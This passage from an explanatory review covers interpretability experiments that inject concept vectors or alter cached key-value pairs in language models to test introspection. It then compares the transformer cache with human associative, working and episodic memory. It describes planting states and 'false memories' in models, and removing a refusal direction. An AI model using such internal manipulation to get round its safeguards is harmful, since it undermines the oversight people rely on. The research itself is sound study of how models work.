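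| The injection pushes every answer towards "yes" | Ask 24 questions with obvious answers (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | Shifts below 0.2 points |
| The injection makes the model unsure | Ask debatable or misleading questions (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | Shifts of up to 8.0 and 25.8 points |
| Any disturbance of that size has the same effect | Inject random vectors of the same length (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | +0.24 points on average, compared with +21.1 for concepts |
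| The vector only makes the concept's name more likely | Ask for a number from a shuffled list (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | Up to 1.66 bits remain |
| Claiming a detection is a pretext for mentioning the concept | Let the model talk about any concept if it detects nothing (Lindsey) | Opus 4.1 still detects 18% of injections |
| The wording of the test invites "yes" | Keep the wording but ask something absurd (Lederman and Mahowald) | "Yes" in up to 16% of coherent answers |
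| The model reacts to anything abnormal | Manipulate the input instead (Singh and colleagues) | Models cannot reliably tell the two apart |

The controls deal well with random noise and a general bias towards "yes", at least in the first-turn design, but other set-ups may not pass them. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* reports that injecting concepts into open models made them more likely to answer "yes" even to questions like "Is the Earth flat?", so each new set-up needs its own check.

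Uncertainty is harder to rule out as an explanation. The shift of 25.8 points came from misleading questions such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", where the right answer is no but many people believe otherwise. In several conditions, these questions shifted more than the injection question. With the explanatory document, the injection question shifted by 39.1 points, more than any of the controls. The comparison is rough because there were only four misleading questions, and one asked whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

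The wording of the test also matters. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen3-235B that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half of the trials, then asked whether he was doing so. The model always said no when there was no injection, but said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers with an injection at one setting. In a similar test at the same setting, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of answers. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

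These rates never reached those for injections into the model itself at the layers the researchers consider reliable. But the researchers have since withdrawn a stronger claim based on the comparison with the other model. They had taken the gap between the two questions as evidence of direct access to internal states, then found that longer prompts about the model itself gave similarly low rates, so prompt length explained much of the gap.

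### How the answer forms

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of features behind Gemma 3 27B's reports. "Gate" features in later layers promote "No", the model's default answer. "Evidence carrier" features, in the layers soon after the injection, respond to unusual vectors and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these suppress the same gates. When the gates are weak enough, the model says it detects something.

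This circuit could explain how a model detects a planted concept without identifying it, since the gates only need to respond to something unusual. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. The circuit is also consistent with the signal fading in the last layers of the Qwen model, but nobody has tested whether similar features cause the fading.

The default "No" seems to come from training done after the model has learned to predict text. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose intermediate versions are public, false alarms fell to almost zero only after a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

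Macar and colleagues then removed the direction in Gemma's internal vectors associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that training to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts. That may explain why vague questions, which don't mention tampering with a model's internals, worked better than accurate ones in the smaller Qwen model.

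They also found evidence against a single direction that pushes the model towards "yes". If one existed, a vector pointing from concept A to concept B might trigger detection, but the reverse vector would push towards "no". Yet among pairs of concepts that the model detected well, both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of cases.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how a later token retrieves the planted state from the cache, which the results above do not show. The researchers injected a concept vector at just one of ten labelled tokens. The model had to give that token's label or answer "none", and the researchers scored only its first output token. Since the vector was present at one earlier position, information about it could reach the final position only through attention.

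| Model | Right position named (chance 10%) | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

The accuracy is probably higher than it would be for arbitrary concepts, because the researchers kept the 300 that worked best in earlier trials. Two controls support the result. Accuracy was below chance when the researchers injected random vectors of the same length. It was also low when they put the concept's name in the text instead of injecting the vector, so in this task the models responded differently to a change in the words than to a change in their internal states.

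In each model, one or two attention heads in a single layer supplied most of the information about position. Zou and colleagues call them router heads. After an injection, these heads attended less to the affected token than to the one right after it, probably because a lower layer had already copied the planted concept to that next token. When the researchers redirected the heads to the token after a different candidate, that candidate became the most common answer in all three models, though less consistently in Gemma.

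A separate group of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model reported positions much less often, even though the router heads still supplied the location. The model can therefore answer "none" even when the planted state's location has reached the final token.

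### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria. The first-turn design meets them to different degrees.

The model's description of its state must be accurate. With a suitable prompt, a model that says a state was planted is usually correct, since false alarms can stay below 1%. But the Qwen model also falsely agreed that researchers had fine-tuned it, and large models often name the wrong concept. At best, the models are right only that something was unusual.

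The model's description of its state must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state were different. Detection meets this criterion, because the injection is the only difference between the runs and it changes the answer. Identification meets it only in part, because the answer follows the injected concept for "programming" and "truth" but not for "cats" or "bread".

The influence must also be internal, meaning that it must not pass through text the model has written. To test for this, Lindsey required the model to claim a detection before it named the concept. The first-turn design and the test with ten labelled tokens both guarantee that the influence is internal, because the model writes nothing before its answer.

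Finally, the model must have a metacognitive representation, registering a fact about its own state instead of just turning the state into words. A cat vector that makes the model say "cat" does not meet this criterion. Lindsey uses yes/no questions to add a step between the state and the answer, but acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say that none of their results requires such a representation. The planted concept may simply persist in the cache, where later tokens read it as they would anything else about the first turn.

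Singh and colleagues argue that a good test needs a case where the two accounts predict different answers. An experimenter could inject "cat" into the first turn in some trials and write about cats in that turn in others, with cats equally prominent in the cached entries in both cases. The experimenter would then ask the model whether the concept came from the text or from an injection. A model that reads only the concept would give the same answer in both cases, while one that also registers its source could tell them apart.

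## Comparing the cache with associative, working and episodic memory

The cache resembles human associative, working and episodic memory in some ways and not in others. Psychologists use these terms, respectively, for memory of links between items, of what a person is working on now, and of past events. People often call the cache the model's working memory, and the results on planted states make that comparison appealing, because a later token retrieved something that no earlier word had recorded.

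### Associative memory

Associative memory links items so that one brings back another, as a face can bring back a name. Similarly, a Hopfield network, a type of neural network from 1982, recovers a complete stored pattern from a damaged version of it. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) showed that attention performs the same calculation as a modern version of this network.

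Their network stores patterns $x_1, \dots, x_N$, which are vectors, and receives a cue $\xi$, another vector. Every possible cue has an energy, which is low near a stored pattern if the patterns are distinct enough:

$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(\beta\, x_i\cdot\xi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi\cdot\xi + \text{constant}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the network prefers the best match. The slope of $E$ is the cue minus a weighted average of the patterns, so the slope is zero where the cue equals that average. The update rule replaces the cue with the average:

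$$\xi^{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, x_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(\beta\, x_i\cdot\xi)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(\beta\, x_m\cdot\xi)}$$

Suppose the network stores three patterns and receives the cue (0.8, 0.3), a damaged version of (1, 0):

| Stored pattern | Match with the cue | Weight if β = 5 | Weight if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 92% | 55% |
| (0, 1) | 0.3 | 8% | 34% |
| (−1, 0) | −0.8 | Under 0.1% | 11% |
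| New cue | | (0.92, 0.08) | (0.44, 0.34) |

With $\beta = 5$, one update brings the cue most of the way to (1, 0), and a second brings it to (0.99, 0.01). With $\beta = 1$, the result is a blend that matches none of the stored patterns.

The weights $p_i$ come from the same softmax as attention weights. If the keys are the stored patterns, the query is the cue and $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, the rule gives a weighted average of keys. Multiplying this average by another learned matrix gives a weighted average of values, which is the output of an attention head. In this derivation, each value is a projection of its key, but a transformer computes the value directly from the residual stream, so the value can contain information that the key lacks.

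Because of that change, the head returns a weighted mix of the stored values instead of a restored copy of the cue. If the values stored with the three patterns were (2, 0), (0, 6) and (4, 4), the head would return (1.85, 0.46) at $\beta = 5$, which is mostly the first value. A Hopfield network can clean up its output by using it as the next cue, but a transformer adds the output to the residual stream, and the next layer compares a new query with different keys. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) therefore limits the exact match to a single attention head whose projection matrices leave the vectors unchanged.

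Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update is usually enough to retrieve a pattern when the stored patterns are well separated, and that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the length of the vectors. But the keys of a real text are not random, and compression results suggest they vary mostly along a minority of directions. The storage result therefore doesn't show how many cached entries a head can tell apart. When several patterns are similar, the network settles on their average. Ramsauer and colleagues report that heads in the first layers of transformers mostly average over everything, while heads in higher layers average over smaller groups.

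This averaging limits the comparison with human associative memory. Someone who confuses two colleagues usually says one of their names, whereas a head that attends equally to two entries returns a mixture of both values. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) treats keys as roles and values as their fillers, and argues that a head retrieves the right filler most cleanly when keys differ strongly and attention concentrates on few of them. Otherwise entries interfere. Dhayalkar suggests this may be why models confuse variables in reasoning problems, but the paper is conceptual and does not test the explanation.

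The cache also differs in how it stores things. A classic Hopfield network stores all its patterns in one set of connections, so adding a pattern alters the store for the others. With small errors allowed, a network of 1,000 units can hold about 138 random patterns. An ordinary cache adds a separate entry for each token and never rewrites the old ones. The matrix in *Tensor Cache*, which takes in entries that have left a sliding window, is closer to the classic design:

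$$A \leftarrow \lambda A + \eta\,(k \otimes v)$$

$k \otimes v$ is the table of products of every number in the key with every number in the value, and $\eta$ sets the strength of each write. Each new pair multiplies the strength of the older pairs by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.99, a pair retains less than 1% of its strength after 500 more writes. This forgetting is gradual, whereas eviction removes the entry at that position completely and at once.

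### Working memory

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person keeps ready and works on during a task, such as the running total in mental arithmetic. Estimates of its capacity depend on the test. Adults can typically repeat about seven digits, but they can hold only about four chunks, which are groups of items that a person has learned to treat as one, such as a familiar date.

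Early tests seemed to show a similar limit in language models. In the *n*-back task, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. In the 2-back version, for example, the third letter of T, L, T is a match. Performance drops as *n* grows, and psychologists treat the point where it drops sharply as a measure of capacity. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) found such a drop in ChatGPT and interpreted it as a capacity limit.

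*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) gives a better explanation, which is that weak models had difficulty following the instructions. Their errors fit a different task, as if a model told to compare letters three places apart had compared letters two places apart. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, tended to start with the right task and drift to another as its errors accumulated. A transformer with a full cache still has the entry for a letter three places back, so it has to find the right position rather than keep the letter from fading.

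Newer models show no such drop. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were close to perfect on all ten, including 1- to 3-back. Every model repeated lists of up to 20 digits without error, while the people averaged 6.88 digits. Telling the models to behave like people with limited memory made little consistent difference.

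Wang and colleagues had to limit what the models could read to get scores closer to people's. They let a model write summaries into four labelled slots and then answer from those alone, so the cache no longer held any entries for the original text. The scores became more human, especially on short lists, but the errors still differed. When people got one digit wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71% of the time. Models with four slots did so 94% of the time and tended to cut the end off a list. Models that were only told to be forgetful did so 56% of the time and often changed one or two digits in the middle.

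### Old values that stay in the way

Models reach a limit when a text contains many outdated versions of the same fact. Psychologists call it proactive interference when something a person learned earlier gets in the way of something newer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models for it with long lists that gave each of 46 categories, such as "tools" or "landform", between 3 and 400 values in mixed order. The models then had to give the latest value for each category.

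Each doubling of the number of values lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. At first, the wrong answers were values that came just before the latest one. With more interference, they came from much earlier in the list, and eventually the models gave values that had never appeared. Larger models were more resistant to interference, but across 30 models, maximum context length had no significant effect.

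The length of the list does not explain the decline either. Wang and Sun kept the list at 46 categories, with a fixed number of values for each, and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when asked about two categories and below 5% when asked about all 46. The order of the values also mattered. When each category's values were grouped together instead of mixed with those of other categories, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a certain number of values per category and then collapsed.

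Attention suggests a possible mechanism, though Wang and Sun did not examine the models' internals. Suppose the latest value's key scores $s$ points higher than the keys of the $n - 1$ earlier values, which all score the same. Its attention weight is then

$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n - 1}$$

With $s = 3$, the latest value gets 91% of the weight when there are 3 values, 41% when there are 30 and 5% when there are 400. Its cached entry is the same in each case, but with 30 or 400 values the others together outweigh it. This is only a sketch of why more competing values make retrieval harder, because a real model has many heads and layers that can make the selection more precise.

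People suffer from interference too, but Wang and Sun cite experiments in which the damage levels off. The usual explanation is that people can detach an outdated value from its category before they store a new one. A transformer can't remove a cache entry this way and can only learn queries that avoid it. Telling the models to ignore earlier values helped little. The comparison is loose because the human experiments use far shorter lists. Wang and Sun tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may withstand more interference.

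### Holding the text and holding a result

Digit span, *n*-back and the updating lists all test whether a model can find something written in the text. Mental arithmetic also requires keeping a running total that is not in the text. To compare the cache with working memory in this sense, an experiment has to show that the cache holds a result that does not appear in the text.

The cache can carry information that isn't in the text. The edited preference in Qwen3-4B reached the next digit through the cache alone, and Claude worked out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence. Qin and colleagues showed the same for structure that a model works out as it reads. Their main text was "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and a donor text had the same form with the names Daisy, Eve and Fiona. They replaced the model's internal vectors at the first "Beth" with those from the first "Eve".

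After the swap, the model treated Alice as Eve's mother. If the vectors at "Eve" had recorded "has mother Daisy", it should have named Daisy. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the sentence about Carol still named Beth. The model had apparently stored a place in the family separately from the name that filled it, and the swap put a new name in the same place. Its answers described a family that appeared in neither text, which is good evidence that the stored entries hold more than a copy of the words.

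Models do not reliably hold a result when asked to. When told to choose a secret number, they mostly did not settle on one until they had to answer. A person can pick a number and remember it by rehearsing it, without writing it down.

The cache resembles working memory in that later steps use it to continue the current task. The term is still misleading about capacity, because the cache can hold a whole book while a person holds a few chunks, and about control, because the model cannot clear or update an entry. The part of the cache that a new token reads is closer to the psychological idea, because it is small and is the only part the token's layers can process.

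### Episodic memory

Episodic memory is memory for particular events, including when and where they happened. Remembering a walk in Paris last spring is episodic, while knowing that Paris is the capital of France is not. Researchers often study episodic memory with free recall, in which people read a list of words and then repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall a word that was near it in the list, more often the one after it than the one before.

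An influential account of this pattern is the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR). It assumes that people carry a slowly changing mental context and link each word to the context in which they met it:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{IN}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the context after word $i$, and $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is what the word adds to it. The letter $\beta$ now stands for how much each word changes the context. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the context after "light, cat, table" contains 0.6 of "table", 0.48 of "cat" and 0.38 of "light". Neighbouring words therefore have similar contexts. Recalling "cat" brings back its context, which brings back its neighbours. Words after "cat" are more likely to be recalled than words before it, because "cat" is part of their context.

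*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares this model with induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "light cat table water" and later "cat" again, an induction head attends to "table" and makes it more likely as the next word. In one version of the circuit, a head in an earlier layer attends from the second "cat" to the first and copies the first one's position into the residual stream. The induction head then uses that position to attend to the word after it.

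This circuit closely parallels CMR, since both use the repeated word to recover where it occurred, then use that place to find what came next. But CMR updates its context word by word, while a transformer's position code is fixed in advance. Induction heads can also use a second circuit, in which a lower head stores "cat" at the position of "table" as a label for later search. The second circuit matches CMR less well because it does not retrieve a context first, and nobody has shown that large models use the first circuit.

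Ji-An and colleagues also compared behaviour by fitting CMR to the attention scores of individual heads in 12 models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable settings. Removing the 10% of heads most similar to CMR made most of the models worse at using earlier text to predict later words, more so than removing random heads. This does not show that the resemblance to human recall was what helped, since these heads may also do other things, and other heads may compensate for a removal.

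### One word ahead

The similarity is weaker in what models write. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a list of 500 random words followed by a repeat of the word from the middle of the list. They measured how likely each model was to continue with each of the other words, averaging over 5,000 random orders so that the effects of links in meaning cancelled out.

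Five of the eight models clearly favoured the word right after the repeated one, with almost no preference for the repeated word's other neighbours. The base version of Mistral 7B mostly repeated the word itself, and both versions of Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no preference for any position. People most often recall the next word, then the one before, then the word two places ahead, whereas a model that favours only the next word is reciting the list in order.

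Part of the difference may come from the stage that each study measured. Ji-An and colleagues fitted attention scores before the softmax, which exaggerates differences between scores. If the next word scores 6 and its neighbour 3, the softmax gives the next word about 20 times as much weight as its neighbour. A head could therefore have a broad, human-like curve of scores and still pass on little except the next word.

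Induction heads seem to cause the one-word preference. In the chat version of Mistral, the next word had a probability of about 4%. Removing 100 induction heads lowered it to 1.4%, while removing 100 other heads raised it to 6.9%. Removing induction heads also disrupted recall in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. When copying lists of 14 letters, the model followed the right order 98% of the time, compared with 28% after 50 induction heads were removed and 90% after 50 random heads were removed.

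Models also lack the human tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. In people, the advantage for the last items shrinks when recall is delayed, a finding that *GENESIS* (2025), a computational model of human memory, reproduces. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a model on lists of 12 words and found that it recognised the studied words perfectly at every position. Lists of 12 words may be too easy to show the effect, since several models in the test with 500 words slightly favoured the latest ones.

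### Encoding, forgetting and source

An episodic memory records the circumstances of an event, such as the place, the mood and the approximate time. A cache entry also depends on its circumstances, but only on the text before it. The cache is the same whether a user returns to a conversation after a minute or a week, unless the software adds the date to the text.

People reconstruct events from fragments and general knowledge, so they sometimes remember things that did not happen. After studying "bed", "rest" and "tired", many people are sure that "sleep" was on the list. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* found the same kind of error in language models, though mainly on recognition tests, since their recall was nearly perfect. The cause must be partly different in models, because a model with a full cache still has an entry for every word on the list. The model probably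 judges "sleep" by how well it fits the other words instead of searching for an exact match.

Recalling an event can change a person's memory of it, whereas a model's answer adds new entries to the cache without changing the old ones. If the model wrongly says that "sleep" was on a word list in its context, later tokens can attend to both the list and the wrong answer, and the model may rely on either.

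People can often say how they know something, such as whether they saw an event or heard about it, but they make mistakes. The cache holds less information about where its contents came from. Keys usually encode position, so the model can use word order when processing later tokens, but identical text produces identical entries whoever wrote it. When Qin and colleagues altered a small set of key-value pairs, the models answered as if the altered relationships had been in the text, and the researchers call the results "false memories". The tests with planted concepts likewise gave little evidence that a model can distinguish a state someone inserted from one the text produced.

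The table compares an ordinary cache, which keeps every entry, with the three human systems.

| Property | Cache | Associative memory | Working memory | Episodic memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | One entry per token, up to the model's maximum length | No known fixed limit | About four chunks | No known fixed limit |
| Loss | None until the software deletes entries | Gradual, and worse when links are similar | Within seconds without rehearsal | Gradual, often detail first |
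| Rewriting | None; new entries only add to old ones | New links can weaken old ones | Constant | Recall and later information can change a memory |
| Access by cue | A query returns a weighted mixture of values | One item brings back another | Current contents are directly available | A word or place brings back an event and its neighbours in time |
| Access by layer | Usually only in the layer that wrote the entry | No known equivalent | No known equivalent | No known equivalent |
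| Record of source | Position, but not who wrote the text | Often none | Usually clear during the task | Often present, but open to error |
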